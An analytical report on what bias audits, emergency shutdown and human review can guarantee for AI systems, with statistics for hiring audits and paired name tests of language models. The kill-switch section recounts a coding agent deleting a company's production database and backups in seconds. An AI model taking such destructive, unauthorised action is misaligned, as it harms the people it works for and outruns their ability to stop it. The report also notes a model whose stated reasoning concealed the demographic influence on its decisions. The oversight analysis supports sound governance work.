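# Bias audits, kill switches and human review of AI systems: what each can and cannot guarantee

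## Three ways of controlling an AI system, and what a guarantee would mean

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank job applicants, assess loan requests, write software and answer customers. Laws and company policies rely on three mechanisms to control these systems. A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system treats or affects groups of people differently. A kill switch, or emergency stop, is any way to quickly stop a system or cut off its access. In human review, a person checks a system's outputs and has the power to override them. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most expensive systems to maintain the ability to shut them down, but the bill was still in a House committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

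The three mechanisms work on different material and at different times. Suppose an employer uses a tool to rank a few thousand job applicants, and recruiters interview the people near the top and reject the rest. An auditor looks at many past decisions together, checking who applied, which group each person belonged to and who got an interview. If there are too few past decisions, the auditor can run invented applications through the tool instead. In both cases the auditor sees a sample, either before the tool goes live or well after the decisions went out.

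A reviewer sees one application at a time, along with the tool's score, and can reverse the outcome before the rejection letter is sent. But someone who reads thirty files a day has little chance of noticing that the tool passes women at two-thirds the rate of men. Whoever runs the service, perhaps an HR manager or an engineer at the software firm, controls the kill switch. That person can shut the tool down when there are signs that something is wrong with it as a whole, such as a corrupted data feed or a burst of complaints. This stops the good rankings along with the bad, and somebody then has to read new applications by hand.

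The newer case is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as code, browsers or accounts. An office manager might tell an agent that can change files and send messages to clean up the customer records and write to everyone whose details are out of date. The agent's output is a series of actions, each of which changes something in the world. An auditor can still read the logs of past runs, or run the agent in a simulated office, to check things like whether customers with foreign names get curter replies. A reviewer can approve actions one at a time, but seldom sees all of them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found three developer tools that ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or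 paying. The designers have therefore already decided which actions a person will judge. A kill switch can revoke the agent's accounts but can't undo messages it has already sent.

### Provider and deployer

Who holds each of these controls depends on who made the system and who uses it. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines these roles as provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. So the firm that sells the ranking tool is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a tool for its own use is both. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that when a company outsources development, the definition doesn't specify how much control or involvement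 makes that company a provider.

The division matters for control because knowledge splits along it. The provider knows the model, knows which version is running, and may be able to compare results across customers. The deployer knows its own applicants, its own jobs and what happened after the ranking. Staufer and colleagues describe the same split in HubSpot's Breeze, a product with which businesses assemble their own agents. The platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. (That model comes from yet another company, OpenAI.)

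The power to stop a system is also split between its users and its provider. An employer can stop using the ranking tool immediately but cannot stop it for anyone else. The provider can stop it for everyone, including employers for whom it was working well. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

### What a guarantee consists of

In this report, a guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds within a stated domain and period, provided that stated conditions are met. The claim may be absolute or probabilistic.

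Engineers in older safety-critical industries already write claims in roughly this form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying their methods to advanced AI, quotes a definition of the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), also starts from claims about properties, which argument and evidence must support. An older edition of the companion part on assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, requires a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions but places no requirement on their quality, so compliance alone does not show that a case is sound.

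Now take the statement "the tool had an impact ratio above 0.8 on last year's applicants". (The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and 0.8 is a US rule of thumb.) The property is a number, the domain is the people who applied to this employer, the period is last year, and the conditions are that the records are complete and put people in the right groups. Anyone with the records can recompute the number, so somebody could show the statement to be false.

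The claim "the tool is fair" is too vague to check. It doesn't specify a population or a period, and "fair" could mean equal selection rates, equal error rates, or the same treatment for two applicants with the same qualifications. A tool can meet one of these standards and fail another. Last year's ratio also may not hold this year, because the provider may have updated the model, the employer may have opened different jobs, and different people may be applying. Anyone who applies it to this year's applicants has to argue that none of this changed enough to matter.

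"We can cut off access within five minutes" is also a decent guarantee, provided that someone is on duty, that person holds the right credentials, and the company knows where the system is running. It does not mean that the company can stop any harm, as an incident in April 2026 illustrates. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, if the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is right. A switch that took five minutes to work would have been too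 late to prevent the deletion. The five minutes also presumably start when someone decides to stop the system, so they don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

People overstate human review in the same way. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) examines what the record of a person's approval can support. If the company computes a digital fingerprint of the record and lodges it with an outside service, it can show that the record still matches the fingerprint and that the fingerprint existed by a certain time, but not that the approver understood the consequences. The paper is conceptual and tests no actual system, but it also explains why the expected number of approvals has to come from a source other than the approval log. Suppose the company claims that a person approved every deletion the agent made, and its approval log holds 190 deletions, all with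 a name beside them. If the file server's own records show 200 deletions, the true coverage is 95 percent, and nobody could detect the missing ten from the approval log alone. Brömme stresses that even full coverage of the expected events would not prove that nothing happened outside the recorded systems.

A guarantee can involve probability in two ways. The guaranteed property can itself be probabilistic, as when a reviewer catches eight in ten of the tool's errors on average. Probability can also express how confident anyone should be that the claim is true. For example, a switch that fails one time in ten would pass twenty tests in a row about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so passing all twenty doesn't rule out that failure rate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) deals with this second use of probability. Assessors assign a probability to each item at the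 bottom of the argument, then work out how confident to be in the claim at the top.

### Existence, function and use

Discussions of these mechanisms tend to conflate three questions: whether the mechanism exists, whether it works when someone uses it, and whether anyone will use it. A favorable answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

It is easiest to establish that a control exists. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four have no documented way even though they run autonomously. But the researchers read documents and did not test the products, so their count does not show whether any of the 20 controls works.

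Auditors of company accounts have long treated this as a separate matter. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees them, told auditors in a standard from the 2000s to determine whether a control "operated as designed" and whether the person performing it had the necessary authority and qualifications. Few organisations seem able to say this much about their AI systems. ISACA (2026), an association of IT audit and security professionals, asked more than 3,400 people in the field how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56 percent did not know, 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent thought it would take longer. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 39 percent could not say whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. ISACA's *The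 AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process and tested it regularly. These figures reflect what respondents believed, not measured shutdown times, and some of those who didn't know may have a colleague who does.

Whether anyone will use a working shutdown mechanism depends mostly on what people stand to lose. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who considers a local cut-off technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks companies would be reluctant to do it because they would lose money and fall behind competitors. They might also have to decide before they had all the information.

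Reviewers have incentives too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. Participants showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. In this study, human review was evidently not enough to ensure that biased recommendations were corrected.

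The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, which also concern whether a control exists, works and is used. The system must provide a means to intervene, or the control does not exist. The operator must have the information needed to judge the output, or the review cannot work. Whether anyone will use the control depends on the other two conditions, that the operator is really free to overrule the system and has intentions that fit the role. Audits can also go unused, since an employer can commission a flawless audit and then not act on it.

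### False alarms, missed errors and base rates

Even a mechanism that works will sometimes raise a false alarm, flagging something that was fine, or miss an error and let it through. The number of false alarms and missed errors depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common errors are to begin with.

Suppose the ranking tool rejects 1,000 applicants and 50 of those rejections are wrong, a base rate of 5 percent. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and catches 80 percent of the wrong rejections, but also objects to 10 percent of the correct ones.

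| | Wrong rejections | Sound rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Reviewer agrees | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the reviewer's 135 objections, 95 are false alarms, or about 70 percent. This doesn't mean she is careless. Sound rejections outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate on the sound ones produces more false alarms than correct objections. A better tool would make her record look worse, because if only 10 of the 1,000 rejections were wrong, she would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of her work. In the table, she reaches the right verdict on 895 of 1,000 files, while a colleague who approved every rejection would be right on 950 and catch no errors.

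The same arithmetic applies to bias audits and kill switches. In a small sample, an unbiased tool can fall below an impact ratio of 0.8 by chance, and a biased one can score above it. A false alarm with a kill switch means halting a system that was doing nothing wrong, along with all the work that depends on it. An operator who has done this twice may well hesitate to use the switch again.

In hiring, missed errors are also hard to count. An employer finds out how the people it hired turned out, but almost never how the people it rejected would have done. The figure of 10 in the table comes from an invented example, and a real employer wouldn't know it.

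## The statistics of a bias audit

The simplest kind of bias audit compares how often applicants from each group were selected. It ignores how well they would have done the job, so it can be carried out even though employers rarely learn this about the applicants they reject. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but the auditor must first choose which decision to examine, which groups to compare and which data to use, and each choice can change the result.

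### Decision, groups and data

In the hiring example, the tool determines who gets an interview and the recruiters determine who gets an offer. If the tool passes too few women and the recruiters then favor the women who remain, an auditor who looks only at job offers may see no difference between men and women. The US federal guidelines on employee selection, adopted by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies (EEOC, 1978), start with the whole process. If the whole process has no adverse impact, meaning that no group has a substantially lower selection rate, the agencies usually don't ask about its parts. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring tools, and there the auditor examines the tool itself, even if it only screens résumés at an early stage.

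The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) also specifies which groups the auditor must compare: men and women, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. In the city's worked example, the calculation excludes 250 people, about 9 percent of those the tool assessed, because their sex or race is unknown. The auditor must publish the number of people excluded, but nobody can tell from the ratios how they fared.

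Auditors who have no record of people's race sometimes estimate it from data such as surnames and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) compares the error this introduces with ordinary sampling error. In its simulations, a larger sample reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the bias from uncertain group membership. For very small groups, though, sampling error is probably the bigger problem.

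The data should normally be past decisions made with the tool. Several employers may pool their data, and the auditor may use test data if there are too few past decisions for a statistically significant audit. The rule doesn't specify how many are enough. Pooling produces larger samples but can distort the ratio. Suppose one employer has 80 male and 20 female applicants and interviews 60 percent of each group, while another has 20 male and 80 female applicants and interviews 20 percent of each group. Each employer's own ratio is 1, but in the pooled data 52 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women get an interview, a ratio of 0.54. Pooling can also hide a real difference at one employer if the other employers' figures are good.

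### From selection rates to the four-fifths rule

Suppose the auditor finds that the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact. This tool's ratio is exactly 0.8, just high enough not to count as such evidence. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

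Under the guidelines, a difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme brought in an unusual pool of applicants. An employer can also defend a tool that has an adverse impact by validating it, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance. So a ratio of 0.7 is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't settle whether anyone discriminated.

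The impact ratio is also insensitive to disparities when nearly everyone passes. If 95 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass, the ratio is about 0.95, close to parity, yet the tool rejects women twice as often as men. For a lenient filter, an auditor who reports only the ratio of selection rates omits the more informative ratio of rejection rates.

### How much of the ratio is chance

The ratio of 0.8 describes these 200 people exactly. It is subject to sampling error when used to estimate how the tool treats similar applicants in general, which is usually the purpose of the audit.

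A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range from a procedure that would contain the underlying ratio in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For a ratio of two rates, statisticians usually work with its logarithm, whose standard error here is

√(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) ≈ 0.158

Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.36. Dividing and multiplying 0.8 by that factor gives an interval from 0.59 to 1.09. The data are therefore compatible both with a tool that selects women at about 59% of the rate of men and with one that slightly favors women.

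| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 |

With ten times as many people, the interval no longer includes 1, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the tool selects women less often. The interval still includes 0.8, so the underlying ratio may or may not meet the four-fifths rule. In the middle row, the tool selects exactly half of each group, but 100 people per group are still too few to rule out an underlying ratio of 0.76.

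A fair tool can also fail. If the true selection rate is 50 percent for both groups and each has 100 members, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's roughly one time in ten. If the tool selects only 10 percent of applicants, this happens more than half the time, because a difference of two or three people is then enough. In the simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, the rule often signaled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ, and adding a test of statistical significance removed many of these false alarms.

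An audit with a small sample can miss real bias. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several significance tests and found them of limited value in small samples because they have low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. With 100 people in each group, a standard test detects the difference only about 30 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes around 385 people per group. An auditor can calculate the required sample size beforehand. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives formulas for several fairness measures and argues that most work on fairness audits overlooks their statistical side.

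"We found no statistically significant difference" is a weak claim if the sample is small. Claiming that the ratio is above 0.8 requires an interval entirely above 0.8.

Results close to a pass mark can also change with the numerical settings used to run the model, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) put the same models through fairness audits under different settings. The pass mark was a gap of 0.05 between groups. Of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed with the settings, while none of the other 43 did. I would not rely on the exact proportions, because the verdicts share underlying records and the split was made afterwards, but publishing the interval with each verdict would at least show readers which results could change.

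### Small and intersectional groups

Dividing people further makes the groups smaller. In New York's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a rate of 41.2 percent. White men have the highest rate, at 52.2 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.789. Selecting one more woman from this group would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The 95 percent interval for the observed ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.40, from severe disadvantage to a clear advantage.

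The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In this example they could omit three of the 14 intersectional groups, including the 17 women. They would still have to publish each omitted group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio anyway. The exemption is based on a group's share of the data, even though sampling error depends on the number of people in the group. Another of the city's examples has 168 applicants, including four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Each of these two groups makes up 2.4 percent of the applicants, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio for it, although a single person changes the group's selection rate by 25 percentage points.

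Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a tool rejects half of all applicants and all four members of a small group. A tool that ignored group membership would reject all four one time in sixteen (6.25 percent), which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives the smallest share of rejections that would count as statistical evidence of disadvantage for each group size and overall rejection rate.

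Comparing many groups at once adds another difficulty, because the highest selection rate is partly due to chance. If a tool selects each person with a probability of 50 percent, and there are 14 groups of 100 people, the highest group rate will typically be near 58 percent and the lowest near 42 percent, a ratio of about 0.7. An auditor who reports the worst of the 14 ratios without allowing for chance will often wrongly conclude that a fair tool is biased.

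The 1978 guidelines suggest collecting evidence over a longer period, or from similar use elsewhere, when the numbers are too small to be reliable. That helps only if the tool and the applicants stay much the same. For the smallest groups, an audit often can't determine whether the tool is biased.

### Tools that produce scores

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so there is no selection rate to calculate. New York instead uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's scoring rate to get an impact ratio.

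Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this examines the distribution of scores at only one point. In their first constructed case, two groups have the same average score but different spreads. Suppose both average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 8 in group A and 12 in group B, and each group's scores follow a bell curve.

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
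|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89% | 80% | 0.89 (B lower) |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 11% | 20% | 0.52 (A lower) |

The city's measure gives a perfect 1.00, but an employer who interviews only people scoring above 60 points selects group A at about half the rate of group B. This matters because employers with many applicants and few openings tend to care about the top of the ranking, far from the median.

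Filippi and colleagues, who all work at the company Holistic AI, also looked at scores for 77,460 real candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as its cut-off. The researchers checked each model for gender and ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, using the median instead of the actual cut-off changed the verdict under the four-fifths rule. In three of those four, the ratio was below 0.8 at the actual cut-off but not at the median. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the fourth case, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the median.

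The two agreed in 16 of 20 comparisons, but the data came from one company whose cut-off happened to lie near the middle. The disagreement could well be larger for an employer that takes only the top 5 percent. The researchers propose instead averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. They concede that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it. That seems better where possible, although a provider with hundreds of customers may face hundreds of cut-offs.

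### Measures that count errors

Selection rates don't measure whether the tool was right. If 50 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants are qualified, a tool that selects exactly the qualified people has an impact ratio of 0.4. Some auditors therefore compare errors instead, which requires knowing how things turned out.

The best-known dispute about these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica argued that it was biased against Black defendants, and critics replied that its scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. The two sides relied on different measures:

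- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labeled high-risk.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who did reoffend whom the tool had labeled low-risk.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who went on to reoffend.
- Calibration, in the sense that matters here, requires that people with the same score reoffend equally often, whichever group they belong to.

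ProPublica's case rested on the two error rates. In the Broward County data its reporters had collected, the false positive rate was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28 and 48 percent, respectively (Chouldechova 2016, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). The tool's defenders pointed out, also correctly, that COMPAS was roughly calibrated.

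### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that a simple identity connects these quantities. Take N people, of whom a share p reoffends. The tool correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which follows from the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who did not reoffend gives

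FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates p, their false positive rates must differ. Here is the calculation for 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labeled high-risk | 350 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
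| Of these, labeled high-risk | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A member of the first group who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as one in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders. The gap could be closed by labeling more people in the second group high-risk until its false positive rate also reached 30 percent. If the false negative rate stayed the same, 240 of its members would then be labeled wrongly and 140 correctly. A high-risk label would be right 70 percent of the time in the first group and 37 percent in the second, and a judge who knew this would have reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

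In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. The error rates imply a PPV of about 62 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so the label was about equally reliable for both groups. If both groups had had the same PPV and false negative rate, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was actually almost twice as high. The identity therefore forces some imbalance in the errors but does not determine how that imbalance is divided between false positives and false negatives.

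*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a parallel result at the same time, for scores rather than high-risk and low-risk labels. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people with a score of 30 percent, about 30 percent reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can come close to holding only if one of these special cases nearly holds. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so the limit applies to a panel of human experts as well as to an algorithm.

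### Choosing a measure

A system may not need to satisfy every measure at once, because the law or the purpose of the decision can determine which one matters. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a measure, but they note that the law sometimes mandates equal average scores across groups. Their theorem does not rule out choosing one measure and defending the choice.

Chouldechova's analysis shows how the purpose of a risk label can determine which error rate matters most. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in punishment between the groups is then 12 months times the difference in false positive rates, or about 2.6 months with the COMPAS figures. That is a strong reason to look at false positives. If the label instead leads to an offer of support, a false positive gives someone help they didn't need,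 and the false negative rate matters more because it measures the share of people who needed help but weren't offered it. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* also says that the choice of measure in medicine depends on context, since patient populations and the consequences of errors differ.

This reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

People involved in the same decision can have different purposes. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, while a judge who has to act on the label cares about how often it is right. Even if everyone agrees to compare false positive rates, they still have to agree on how finely to divide the groups. Chouldechova found that the gap in these rates persisted among people charged with misdemeanors who had similar numbers of prior offenses, and equal overall rates would not guarantee equal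 rates within such subgroups. The measure also has to be chosen before the results are known, since a provider that calculates six measures and then picks one can nearly always find a flattering one.

The legal treatment of disparities can also change, as is now happening in the United States. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. Workers could still sue, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination.

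On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of those guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). These parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Liability for disparate impact would remain, because it comes from Title VII itself. A separate proposal to drop the guidelines' record-keeping duties may matter more for auditors, who can't compute impact ratios without data on applicants' race and sex. Together with a plan to end employers' yearly workforce reports, it could remove the main federal requirement to collect that data.

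### When the target is biased

All the error-based measures rely on the recorded outcome being accurate. In the COMPAS debate, "reoffending" means a new arrest. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and so is every error rate that depends on them.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to find patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex medical needs. The tool predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment because access to care is unequal, and so they run up higher costs than equally sick Black patients. Black patients were therefore less likely to enter the programmes than white patients with the same need.

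The tool was built to predict costs, and it did so equally well for Black and white patients, according to the summary of the study in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. An auditor who treated cost as the correct outcome to predict and compared prediction errors between the two groups would have found nothing wrong.

In a hypothetical example, two patients are equally ill. One sees doctors regularly and will cost $8,000 next year, and the other has trouble getting appointments and will cost $5,000. The tool predicts both amounts exactly, and the programme admits everyone above $6,000, so the second patient gets no extra care. Yet measured against cost, there are no false positives or false negatives, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. Because prediction is perfect, this is also one of the two special cases in which Kleinberg and colleagues'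 three conditions all hold.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* repeats these figures. The size of the change may not carry over to other hospitals because, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, the study covered a single algorithm at one academic medical center. The same problem can arise wherever a proxy relates differently to the real goal in different groups, and hiring has many such proxies. For instance, a tool trained on past recruiters' ratings can reproduce their preferences, and an auditor who checks it against the same ratings will find it accurate.

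A comparison of selection rates doesn't depend on the target in this way, so it might have revealed that fewer Black patients entered the programme, but not how many should have. To determine that, an auditor needs a second measure of need that doesn't depend on spending, such as the number of active chronic conditions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* starts the audit with model definition, where the auditor checks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This check requires knowledge of how people come to see a doctor, which cost data can't replace.

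## Testing with altered inputs, and what an auditor may see

An auditor who doesn't trust the recorded outcomes, or has none, can instead submit two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compare the tool's responses. Because both applications describe the same qualifications, the auditor doesn't need to know who would have done the job well. The auditor also doesn't need data on real applicants' race or sex.

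### How a paired test works

Economists first used this design on human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the method to 14 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They took 6,006 real ads for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Within a pair, only the first and last names differed. In the prompt (the written instructions to the model), they asked it to act as an HR manager and answer yes or no to inviting the candidate for a phone interview. They submitted each profile separately.

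Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out. The gap comes entirely from the discordant pairs, in which only one candidate gets a yes. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the discordant pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

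(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so this gap is almost certainly real. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Getting the same precision by comparing two unrelated sets of applicants would take nearly three times as many applications, because differences in their qualifications would add noise.

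A statistically clear gap can still look small in a selection-rate audit. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91 percent of all candidates, so the impact ratio was roughly 0.98, even though the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones.

### What studies of hiring have found

The best-known result is from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three models that convert texts into lists of numbers, which a computer can use to measure how similar a résumé is to a job description. They added names to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked whose résumés were among the 10 percent most similar. White names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. These percentages don't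 measure how large the gaps were.

The researchers had chosen white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to mirror the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent. Part of the apparent effect of race may therefore have come from how often the models had encountered each name. Using equally common names better isolates race, but the original names are closer to what real applicants experience.

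Newer models often show the opposite bias. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues tested, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, favored women by 5.80. The researchers suspect that developers' later training methods caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about models from that period in general.

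A model that shows a small gap in such a test may also show a larger one when the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found gaps near zero. They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With these additions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates to interview more often than white ones, and the interview rates differed by 6 to 9 percent. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. Across the study, the differences reached 12 percent and consistently favored Black and female candidates.

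The models' stated reasoning did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. They found no mention of either in its reasoning, so a recruiter who read these explanations would have seen nothing to object to.

### Equal on average, unstable for individuals

Names can also change many individual decisions without favoring any group. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, yet the two candidates got different answers in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs, or nearly 12 percent. The differences went in both directions about equally often. Some may have had little to do with race, since two names from the same group might also have led to different answers.

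*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) included a check for this kind of noise. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, which signaled different combinations of race and gender. Three sentences of each summary reported facts, and the fourth assessed how well the candidate suited the job. Two models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

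When the judges saw the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher. When they saw only the fourth sentence of the summary, the differences between groups became negligible, but the scores of individual candidates varied more. With a pass mark of 6, the share of name pairs with different decisions rose from 5.6 to 8.8 percent with one judge and from 2.9 to 10.2 percent with the other. Showing the judges all four sentences is probably closer to how an employer would use a summary, though no human recruiters took part in the study. With all four sentences, decisions differed in 4.4 percent of name pairs.

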